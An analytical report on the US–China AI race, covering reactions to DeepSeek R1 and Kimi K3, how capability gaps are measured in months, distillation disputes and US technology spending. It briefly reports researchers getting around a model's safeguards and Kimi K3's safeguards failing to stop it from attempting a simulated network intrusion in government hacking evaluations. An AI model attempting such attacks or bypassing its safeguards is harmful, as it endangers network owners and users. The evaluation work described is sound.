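The slogan "AI's Sputnik moment" came from Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and Trump ally. On the morning of the market fall, Hetzner (2025), in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*, reported that Andreessen had compared R1 to the Soviet satellite. Chuck Schumer, the leading Democrat in the Senate, used the same phrase to argue that Congress should invest in AI. Rampell (2025), a partner at Andreessen's firm, welcomed the shock in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* because it would make Americans try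 harder. He recalled that Sputnik had turned the United States from a laggard in space into the country that landed on the Moon.

Trump told House Republicans on the Monday that R1 should be "a wake-up call for our industries". The Hill reported that he also said it could be a positive development, because "instead of spending billions and billions, you'll spend less" and get the same result. He also mentioned revoking President Biden's order on AI safety the week before. David Sacks wrote that R1 "shows that the AI race will be very competitive" and that Trump had been right to revoke the order, because it had held American companies back while China imposed nothing similar. Sacks was wrong about China, which, as Meyer noted, had recently adopted extensive safety rules for AI companies. Sheehan called Chinese regulation far more burdensome than anything in the United States.

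Sam Altman called R1 "an impressive model" and promised much better ones, according to Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025). He wrote that computing power mattered more than ever and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", as quoted in Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better*.

Amodei concluded that the United States should tighten its chip controls. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and to require millions of chips. DeepSeek could get by with tens of thousands, some of them probably smuggled, but smuggling millions would be far harder. If the controls worked, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time, and they might turn that lead into a lasting one. If the controls failed, China would have it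 too and could put more of its talent and money into military uses. *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that China could simply steal the first such models. It conceded that China might still lack the chips to run enough copies, in which case much of Amodei's argument would still hold.

Others took the same release as a reason to loosen the controls. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to use computing power more efficiently. CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* called for narrower controls with better enforcement. R1 was thin evidence for either side, because DeepSeek had bought most of its chips legally, before the stricter rules of October 2023. But its founder said access to chips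 was his main constraint, which suggests that the controls were a real obstacle.

A few people argued for cooperation. Goldstein and Salib responded to DeepSeek by arguing for calling off a race between equals, and The Diplomat's *US Tech Companies Embrace AI ‘Arms Race’ With China* warned that treating Chinese AI only as a threat would waste chances to agree on common rules. Winter-Levy thought neither the United States nor China was likely to keep a monopoly on very powerful AI, and that governments should start working out how several AI powers could coexist peacefully.

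Most of these people recommended policies they already supported. Amodei had called for stronger chip controls a few weeks earlier, and Sacks was defending a decision that Trump had already made. According to The Diplomat, Scale AI had taken out a full-page newspaper advertisement on inauguration day that declared America must win the AI war. R1 gave all of them a vivid new argument, but it is much harder to find anyone whose policy it reversed.

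### How the stated lead shrank

Estimates of the American lead shrank. Before R1, Eric Schmidt had put it at two to three years, according to The Diplomat, and he then called DeepSeek's rise a "turning point". Amodei's comparison of V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet implied a lead of seven to ten months. In August 2025 Sacks said that since DeepSeek's launch the United States was "only maybe three to six months ahead" in models, according to Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*. He thought the lead in chips was larger, with Nvidia about two years ahead of China's Huawei.

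These numbers don't all measure the same thing. The gap is four months from the first public version of o1 to R1, but about two months if the count ends at the initial version of R1 that Sheehan mentioned. Amodei's longer estimate compared when two general-purpose models were trained, and allowed for V3 still being worse. Switching from one method to another in January 2025 could have cut the estimated gap by half a year without any change in the models.

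The benchmark gap had also narrowed before the panic. Fox Business cites Stanford's AI Index, in which the American lead on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 17.5 points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 a year later. On MMMU, a test of general reasoning, it fell only from 13.5 to 8.1. The MMLU figure probably exaggerates the change, since the best models were already near the top of that scale and had little room to differ. Still, both results predate R1. Well-informed Americans apparently still thought their country was years ahead as late as January 2025, when the perceived gap seems to have closed in about a week.

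### Close, or cheap?

If China is close, the obvious response is to spend more. Ed Mills, an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, expected DeepSeek to push the US government to support AI more. The Oxford political scientist Ben Ansell thought technology billionaires would persuade Trump that the contest was existential, and that investment would keep growing. But if frontier AI is cheap, much of that spending looks wasteful. Robert Trager, also at Oxford, told Meyer that investors were selling because they now thought a "fast follower" could capture most of the gains. In that case, it would not be worth paying ten times as much to be first. He added that nobody yet knew whether this was true.

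RUSI gave two reasons for the panic on 27 January, that good models needed less computing power than the market had assumed and that American companies faced fiercer Chinese competition. The pattern of losses fits the first much better. Investors sold data centre suppliers and chipmakers, including Nvidia and Broadcom, far more heavily than companies that make rival models. Google's parent Alphabet, which competes with DeepSeek directly, fell by only about 4 per cent. The losses also suggest that investors were not acting on a belief in an arms race. Nvidia sells chips to nearly all the American competitors and would profit from an arms race in data centres, so investors who expected the United States to respond to China by building more should have bought its shares.

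Cheaper AI does not necessarily reduce spending, however. CSIS and Mok both mention the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption of it. Analysts at the investment bank Cantor expected the industry to want "more compute, not less" and recommended buying Nvidia shares. Amodei made a slightly different argument, that companies keep their budgets and use any saving to train a smarter model because a smarter model is worth so much. He and Altman both ran companies that depended on investors believing something similar, but their view did not require fear of China. A company might raise its spending after R1 because it feared losing to China or because each dollar now bought more capability, and no one could tell which from spending totals alone.

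Trump's speech contained both beliefs within a few sentences, with a call to compete harder and pleasure at spending less.

Some of the best-known commitments came too early to be responses to the panic. The week before, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle had announced Stargate, their plan for up to $500 billion of data centres. That Friday, Meta said it would raise its capital spending for the year by about half, to as much as $65 billion, and its shares reached a record high.

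### The dissenters

Several analysts rejected the Sputnik comparison within days. RUSI argued that R1 was not a turning point in US-China competition, since Western companies could copy DeepSeek's published methods and apply them with more computing power. It thought China was unlikely to overtake the United States in the medium term if scale continued to matter. CSIS pointed out that Sputnik owed little to American technology, whereas DeepSeek depended on American chips and research.

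They were right on the main point. American technology companies raised their spending plans in the following months, and in August Sacks still considered the United States ahead. A year later, Siegler's *DeepSought* called the episode "more of a hiccup", though still an important one. Sheehan had predicted that other laboratories would soon repeat DeepSeek's results, and by September researchers were applying its methods widely.

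CSIS was less convincing when it suggested that the Chinese government had probably orchestrated the release of R1 and three other Chinese models just before the Lunar New Year. It offered no evidence beyond the timing, and companies have ordinary reasons to finish work before a long holiday. Mok thought the state was unlikely to have planned DeepSeek's rise.

The dissenters' forecasts about chips have held up less clearly. RUSI and Winter-Levy both expected the newer controls to hurt Chinese developers more over time, and Winter-Levy thought this could reopen the gap. Sacks's estimate seven months later shows no such effect on models. But Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University had told Meyer that the controls had so far cut China's training capacity by only 10 to 15 per cent and might need another year or two to have their full effect. By August 2025 the Trump administration had also changed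 the policy, deciding to let Nvidia sell some chips in China again, the opposite of what Amodei had asked for.

Winter-Levy also predicted that R1 would intensify the race by encouraging China and prompting the United States to respond with deregulation, capital expenditure and more energy. Sheehan was less sure about China. Before ChatGPT, he said, the Chinese government had thought it was level with the United States or ahead, and this confidence had contributed to its crackdown on technology companies. The government eased off when ChatGPT showed that China was behind. He thought that DeepSeek's success might eventually lead Beijing to tighten its control of the industry again.

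## Kimi K3 and the size of the US–China gap in 2026

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and within a week people in Washington were saying that the American lead had shrunk from months to weeks. Most careful tests put the best Chinese models of 2026 about four to eight months behind the best publicly available American models, within the range seen since 2023. The estimates vary because the tests cover different skills and express the gap in different units. Most tests also leave out the strongest American models, which the companies have not released.

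### The releases of 2026

DeepSeek previewed V4 in April. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested V4 Pro and said it was the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but about eight months behind the American frontier. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported the result in May.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and Moonshot released K3 a month later. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as V4 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Artificial Analysis, which combines nine benchmarks into one index, ranked K3 third in the world. The risk consultancy RANE (2026) described it as only slightly behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, K3 beat Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot promised to publish the weights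 by 27 July.

Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max within days of K3, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

### "How you lose the AI race"

Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) the day after K3's release. It reported that American AI leaders and policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Fortune (2026) wrote that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as strong as Fable 5 until early 2027. The talk of "weeks" probably arose because Anthropic had released Fable 5 only in June, about a month before K3. If K3 was nearly as good, the US lead looked like about a month.

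On 22 July, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, an article in an Alibaba-owned newspaper, that the US lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks for the first time". Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. He also told Chow that he didn't think "anybody truly knows what's going on".

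David Sacks, who had used R1 to defend the repeal of Biden's safety order, said K3 showed "how you lose the AI race" and warned about American regulation. The US government had recently restricted American models. Fortune reported that the government had temporarily put export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, after Amazon researchers got around Fable's safeguards. The government had also initially told OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to selected partners. Fortune wrote that K3 could lead to looser controls on American companies or harsher measures against Chinese ones.

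Constantin (2026) collected other explanations in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed American immigration policy. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, compared $1 trillion of American capital spending with what China had spent, and wanted Congress to investigate. As with R1, people mostly saw K3 as support for what they already believed.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Washington then argued for months about whether to ban or restrict Chinese models, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Start-ups and large companies signed letters defending open models. Some American products already depended on Chinese models. The American coding company Cursor, for example,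 had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. The article also quotes an analyst, Max Weinbach, who thought K3 was good but that a cheaper OpenAI model was still better.

### Measuring the gap in months

To express a gap in months, a tester finds the American model that a Chinese model equals and counts the time between the two releases. This requires a single score for each model. CAISI gets one with item response theory, a method from school testing that treats models as pupils and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

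*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of solving it. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that best fit all the results. It then converts the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

CAISI (2026) evaluated V4 Pro and gave it a score of 800, compared with 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time. The American model closest to V4 Pro in capability was GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

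DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with American models that were only two months old. They differ from CAISI's results because of the choice of tests. In three mathematics competitions, V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 per cent, about the same as GPT-5.5. But on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that CAISI ran with unpublished questions, V4 Pro scored 46 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 79. On CAISI's own unpublished software test, they scored 44 and 78 per cent. Developers can tune a model to public tests, and the answers can leak into its training data, so the unpublished tests are better evidence. CAISI had also fixed its list of tests before it saw the results.

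CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China, and The Decoder suspected it of a political agenda. CAISI's chart showed the gap widening, while the Artificial Analysis index showed it roughly constant. The suspicion is reasonable, but CAISI's next report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), was more favorable to China. It rated GLM-5.2 equal to a six-month-old American model overall and a four-month-old one in hacking.

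The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. It reports that every frontier model on this index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. In a separate comparison from May, Epoch AI (2026) found that the best open-weight models had been only four months behind closed ones since January.

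The size of the gap in months depends heavily on how it is measured. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the index in April 2026. That was eight months after GPT-5 scored 150.0 and five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5, so the gap was eight months counting from an American model K2.6 had passed, or five counting from one it had yet to match. The gap can also be estimated by converting points to months, using the American frontier's recent rise of about 14 points a year. K2.6 was 6 points below the best American model on the day it came out and almost 8 points below three days later, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which added more than a month to the gap. K2.6's margin of error, 148.4 to 159.3, included the scores of GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and most of the American flagships released between them.

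The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in his essay *On Kimi K3* that K3's preliminary, unofficial score on the same index lay exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. He also thought that K3's benchmark scores overstated its ability, and that its practical performance was not clearly different from what one would expect of a model its size.

### Hacking tests

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published the often-quoted figure of a four- to seven-month lag. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) covers only hacking, and compares open-weight models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons are nearly the same, because the leading open models UK AISI tested were both Chinese.

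On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. UK AISI also had it attack a simulated company network, a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. The gap for open models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months. UK AISI gives the network result less weight because it rests on fewer tests, and warns against drawing conclusions about other skills.

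K3 was too new for that comparison, but on 23 July the two governments jointly published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On ExploitBench, where a model has to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks, K3 scored 32 per cent, while the top American models averaged 76 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, which lets an intruder run any program on the victim's machine. The best models managed it in about half of the 41 cases.

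Fortune had described K3 as "a Mythos-level model" a week earlier. But K3 was worse at hacking than GPT-5.5, which had been out for three months and scored 41 per cent when CAISI ran the same benchmark earlier in July. The two rounds of testing may not be perfectly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent in one and 24 per cent in the other. K3 was still dangerous, because it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

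A lag in months measures how long ago American models reached the level that Chinese models have now. GLM-5.2 matched American models from November 2025 and February 2026. Those models came before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had recorded. UK AISI warns that its estimate of the lag does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

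### Ranks, percentages and votes

By September K3 had fallen from third to ninth in the Artificial Analysis ranking, after Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI released newer models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). The ranking doesn't show how far apart models are, so K3 would drop the same number of places whether the newer American models were slightly better or much better. The timing of the measurement favored K3 in July and may have disadvantaged it in September.

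Bloomberg Intelligence compared Chinese and American models using LiveBench, a broad benchmark whose makers regularly replace the questions. According to its figures, which Mint reported in October, the best Chinese model was 15 per cent behind the best American one early in the year, 9 per cent behind in May and 3 per cent behind after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash. V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and the leading model scored 83.4. The gap looks larger when measured by points lost, since V4.1 Flash lost about 14 per cent more than the leading model. As with MMLU in 2024, part of the narrowing may only reflect scores nearing the top of the scale. But the fall from 15 to 3 per cent is large, and it is the best evidence that the gap really narrowed in 2026.

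K3 was slightly ahead at making web pages but far behind in research-level mathematics. Arena ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. K3 was the first Chinese model to lead its table for front-end coding, or building the parts of websites that users see. The Decoder reported that K3 scored 1,679 to Fable 5's 1,631. On the usual scale for such ratings, that means people would prefer K3's work about 57 per cent of the time. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 solved about 39 per cent, while some American models solved close to 90 per cent.

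| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro and public American models, five fields | 8 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 and American models | 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May | Best open and closed models since January | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI, July | Open and closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
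| Mint, October | Best Chinese and American LiveBench scores | 3 per cent |
| ABC News, September | Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis | Third in July, ninth in September |

Some published estimates of the gap are shorter than any lag in the table. Before K3 appeared, Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) put the gap at roughly two to three months.

Chinese models clearly became more competitive on price. In 2025 CAISI found DeepSeek's models behind American ones on cost as well as performance. In 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than the most competitive American model of similar ability on five of seven benchmarks. UK AISI estimated that one attempt at its network attack cost $1.19 with V4 Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, although V4 Pro did not get as far. A customer who needs only moderate ability may therefore already prefer the Chinese model.

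### Models that outsiders cannot use

The July rankings left out Mythos because, as RANE noted, Anthropic had not released it to the public. CAISI tested an early version, Mythos Preview, and included the results in the report on GLM-5.2. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent, GPT-5.5 41 and Mythos Preview 57, so including the unreleased model nearly doubles the gap. On CAISI's unpublished software test, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent, GPT-5.5 78 and Mythos Preview 80, so including it widens the gap by only two points.

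Mythos Preview existed by April, three months before K3. Comparing K3 with Fable 5, which went on sale in June, therefore partly measures how long Anthropic waited to sell a model of that class. If American companies hold models back for longer, for safety tests or because the government tells them to, the gap between publicly available models shrinks without any progress in China. This can make China look closer and so strengthen the argument against such caution.

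Chinese companies also have unreleased models, and outsiders know less about those. But the companies tend to release models quickly, so the gap between the best models in existence is probably somewhat larger than the gap between public models.

In competition for customers, the gap that matters is between the models they can buy. Unreleased models count for more in a race to AGI, because a company can use its best system for its own research long before it sells access.

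### The distillation dispute

On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an advisory on Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. The agencies said Chinese developers had used aggressive and malicious distillation to extract capabilities from advanced American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

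Evidence that Chinese companies distil American models doesn't show how much it helps them. Mowshowitz considers it clear that Moonshot trained on Claude's outputs, probably mostly Fable 5's, but says this was "nothing close to the whole story". He points out that Moonshot would do this even if it helped only a little. Fable 5 had also been out for less than seven weeks when K3 appeared, so its answers could have shaped only the later stages of training a model that size.

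The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was so weak at hacking. This is plausible because American companies block many of their models' answers about attacking software, so K3 couldn't have learned from them. But K3 was also far behind in hard mathematics, where nobody blocks the answers. A shortage of computing power for the final stages of training would explain both weaknesses.

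K3 also beat every American model in front-end coding, which it would be unlikely to do through copying alone. The USCC, a US government advisory commission, wrote in *Two Loops* (March 2026) that Chinese laboratories had developed advances in model design and training that are now standard across the industry. American companies borrow from Chinese laboratories too, as Cursor did when it used Kimi K2.5.

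Distillation is one form of drafting, which here means any way a follower gains from a leader's work, including copied methods and published ideas. If drafting contributes a lot, the benchmarks overstate what Chinese companies could do alone, and an American slowdown might slow China as well. A follower that depends on its rival's answers can stay close but will find it hard to overtake. Someone defending a computer network, however, faces the same attack whether or not the model behind it was partly copied.

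### Why China seems closer than it measures

In the newsletter ChinaTalk, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked why Americans kept describing China as catching up when evaluations showed it months behind. Qian argued that people confuse the gap in frontier models with six other supposed Chinese advantages. Three are inputs to AI (talent, electricity and data), and three concern what happens after a model is built (commercialisation, the use of open-weight models, and diffusion, meaning how widely an economy uses AI). Qian thinks people mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, raw resources for useful ones, and a few striking examples for the general picture.

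The argument about talent relies on well-known people who returned to China, such as Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin. Qian cites research that followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones and have fewer chips for experiments.

Chinese and American developers train their models largely on the same, mostly Western, web, which weakens the usual claim that surveillance and a huge internet population give China more training data. Only about 1.1 per cent of web content is in Chinese, and Chinese platforms such as WeChat block outside crawlers. Developers are also shifting their emphasis away from raw text. Qian quotes an estimate that the later stages of training took about 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing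 power in early 2024 and would take 55 per cent by late 2026. Those stages need specialised data, which Chinese laboratories still buy.

Epoch AI's estimates contradict the claim about electricity. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but its developers train with far less computation. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and DeepSeek's V3.2 took 4.2 × 10²⁴. GPT-5 took roughly eleven times as much as K2.5, and xAI's Grok 4 more than eighty times as much. Epoch AI labels both American figures speculative, but the one for GPT-5 would have to be wrong by a factor of ten to close the gap. Chinese developers lack chips, and RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) likewise found that export controls were limiting the computing power available to them. Cheap electricity does help China run less efficient chips, as Qian concedes, and it would matter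 more if Chinese factories could make enough of them.

The belief that China leads in open-weight models is largely true. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and American developers for 15.8 per cent. The figures are from a Stanford analysis described in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. The Chinese lead was much larger among developers who adapt models for their own uses. In September 2025, 63 per cent of new adapted models on the site were based on Chinese ones. Japanese and Singaporean national AI projects have also built on DeepSeek and Qwen.

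This popularity matters in the commercial contest. Williams argues in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (2026) that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. But download counts don't measure capability, and they exclude closed American models. The USCC describes a loop in which wide adoption leads to further improvement, which would help popular models move toward the frontier. The loop is probably weaker for open models than for chatbots, because a company that runs Qwen on its own machines sends no data back to Alibaba. Alibaba can still learn from whatever that company publishes.

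China looks weaker commercially. Bloomberg Intelligence expects the Chinese AI industry to stay unprofitable until perhaps 2030, because the developers of more than 1,100 language models are competing on price. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, although its stock market value had reached $65 billion by July 2026. The evidence on how widely China uses AI is harder to judge. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) says that China "may already be years ahead" in deploying AI in factories, ports and hospitals, but counting deployments would not show how much each one achieves.

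Qian goes too far in writing that the Epoch index shows China "nowhere close" to catching up. A lag of a few months is short by the standards of most technologies, and the LiveBench and UK hacking results both suggest that it narrowed. Qian's explanation, that anxiety leads people to pick out evidence that confirms their fear, is hard to test, but it fits the coverage of K3 quite well. The September article that reported K3's fall from third to ninth ran under a headline about China closing the gap.

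On a visit to Washington, Qian asked people who wanted a bigger lead before slowing down how large it would need to be, and none of them had a clear answer.

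## Spending by US technology companies, 2025–2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent about $359 billion on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets in 2025. By October 2026 they expected to spend about twice that in 2026. Their plans mostly did not jump after DeepSeek's R1 or Kimi K3, though they should have if fear of China drove the growth. The companies had announced or signalled much of the 2025 increase before R1 alarmed the markets, and their combined forecast for 2026 barely changed in the three months after K3. There is also a reasonable argument that good Chinese models reduce American investment.

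### Plans before and after the DeepSeek shock

Nvidia's record loss on 27 January 2025 conveniently divides that winter's big announcements, since nothing announced earlier can be an effect of the shock.

| Date | Company | Plan | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 January 2025 | Microsoft | About $80 billion in the year to June 2025 | $20 billion in the quarter to September 2024 |
| 21 January | Stargate | $500 billion over four years | New project |
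| 24 January | Meta | $60–65 billion in 2025 | $39.2 billion in 2024; analysts expected $51.3 billion |
| **27 January** | **Market shock** | | |
| 29 January | Meta | $60–65 billion in 2025 | Unchanged |
| 4 February | Alphabet | About $75 billion in 2025 | Analysts expected about $58 billion |
| 6 February | Amazon | Just over $100 billion in 2025 | About $78 billion in 2024 |

Microsoft and Amazon mostly planned to keep spending at a rate they had already reached. CFO Dive reported that Microsoft had nearly doubled its capital investment to $20 billion in the quarter to September 2024, a rate of $80 billion a year. Amazon spent $26.3 billion in the last quarter of 2024, and GeekWire reported that it planned to continue at that rate, or about $105 billion a year. Axios' *Amazon's cost focus continues amid AI boom* (2024) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October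 that he expected to spend more in 2025 than in 2024. Jassy attributed the increase to generative AI, according to Data Center Dynamics.

Meta and Alphabet did surprise investors. The midpoint of Meta's planned spending range was about 22 per cent above the analysts' estimate given in *Zuckerberg sees Meta 2025 Capex at $60bn to $65bn in 2025* (2025). Alphabet's plan was about 29 per cent above expectations, based on figures in Computing's *Alphabet’s $75 billion AI bet spooks investors as cloud growth slows*. Meta exceeded expectations by nearly as much before the DeepSeek crash, so Alphabet's higher spending can be explained without DeepSeek. In Alphabet's *2024 Q4 Earnings Call*, the finance chief also reminded investors that the company had told them the previous autumn to expect an increase.

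Meta's plan is the hardest of the early ones to classify. Meta announced it four days after R1's release and a month after V3's, and because Meta published open-weight models of its own, it had more reason than most companies to be watching DeepSeek. But four days left very little time to draw up a $60 billion budget in response to R1.

If anything, the shock pressured companies to spend less. An analyst quoted in Fortune (2025) thought DeepSeek's model could make Meta's spending look "bloated, not visionary". On its earnings call two days after the crash, Meta (2025) kept its spending plan, and Mark Zuckerberg said it was probably too early to have a strong opinion on what DeepSeek meant for capital expenditure.

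### The totals through 2026

Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) gives the $359 billion total for 2025, from Bloomberg's calculations. The plans in the table add up to about $318 billion without Stargate, so the four companies overshot them by about $40 billion, although Microsoft's plan covered a different twelve months. For 2026, Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracked how their forecasts changed:

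| Billions of dollars | January 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Much of the growth in planned spending for 2026 came when no Chinese model was causing as much alarm as R1 or K3 did. During the autumn 2025 earnings season, analysts raised their forecast for 2026 spending from $465 billion to $527 billion, according to Goldman Sachs. A few months later, the companies announced plans to spend about $650 billion.

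K3 came out on 16 July, after nearly all of the time between the January and July forecasts had passed. Total forecast spending fell slightly between July and October, when companies had time to react to the release. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, and Meta raised the bottom of its range by the same amount.

A company can't easily raise its spending within a few months if chips and buildings are already scarce, so K3's effect might appear only in the plans for 2027. Those plans seem very likely to be much larger. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars between the four companies is likely. But six weeks before K3, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) had already projected over $1 trillion in 2027 for the same four companies and Oracle. It extended a trend that had held well.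 The projection for the first quarter of 2026 was $155.1 billion, and the companies spent $156.1 billion.

That trend, growth of 70 per cent a year since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, comes from Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*. ("Hyperscalers" are the companies with the largest cloud data centres.) The trend is a good baseline for measuring any effect of K3, but it includes spending from 2025, so any effect of R1 should be measured against the growth rate before January 2025 instead.

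Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending growing by 56 per cent in 2024, 73 per cent in 2025 and 87 per cent in 2026, so growth accelerated after R1. At the 2024 growth rate, spending would have been about $377 billion in 2025 instead of $416 billion, and about $590 billion in 2026 instead of $777 billion. About a quarter of the 2026 spending would then be growth beyond the 2024 rate. However, a single year is an unreliable baseline, and China is only one of several possible causes of the acceleration. Totals also differ between sources, partly because some count Oracle or leased equipment.

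Purchases of computing power did not accelerate in the same way. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023.

### What executives told investors

On calls with investors, executives mostly attributed the spending to customer demand. Alphabet's finance chief said the company had ended 2024 with more demand than capacity. Jassy said that Amazon's cloud business could grow faster if it had more data centres, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *Amazon earnings recap*. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, cited "cloud and AI demand signals" in October 2024. Miller (2026) still reported much the same explanation in *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*.

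There is good evidence that the demand was real. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's cloud revenue rose by 39 per cent and Microsoft Azure's by 48 per cent. Epoch AI estimated in June that use of AI models, measured in tokens, was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve it was growing three- to fourfold. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* surveyed 180 technology executives at large American companies and found that none planned to cut their AI budget.

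When analysts asked about DeepSeek, Jassy and Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, argued that cheaper AI would increase total use. Pichai said that falling costs would make more uses feasible, and "that's why you're seeing us invest to meet that moment". *Computing* quoted this remark as evidence that Alphabet had to stay competitive in "the AI arms race". Pichai did not mention an arms race in his answer. Later in the call, when discussing AI agents for consumers, he said the market felt "very far from a zero-sum game".

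Some companies spent to keep up with American rivals, which is an arms race in a loose sense, but one that doesn't involve China. *Meta beats on Q4 revenue* (Goldman, 2026) described Meta's plan to spend up to $135 billion as an attempt to catch up with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had pulled ahead of Meta's in 2025.

Zuckerberg came closest to telling investors that China was a reason for the spending. On Meta's January 2025 earnings call, he said that there would be one global open-source standard, that "for our kind of national advantage" it should be American, and that DeepSeek had strengthened his conviction about this. But he was explaining why Meta published its models. When another analyst asked about DeepSeek and the cost of infrastructure, he talked about the expense of serving billions of users. He also said Meta would copy useful ideas from any new competitor, including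 DeepSeek, "whether it's a Chinese competitor or not".

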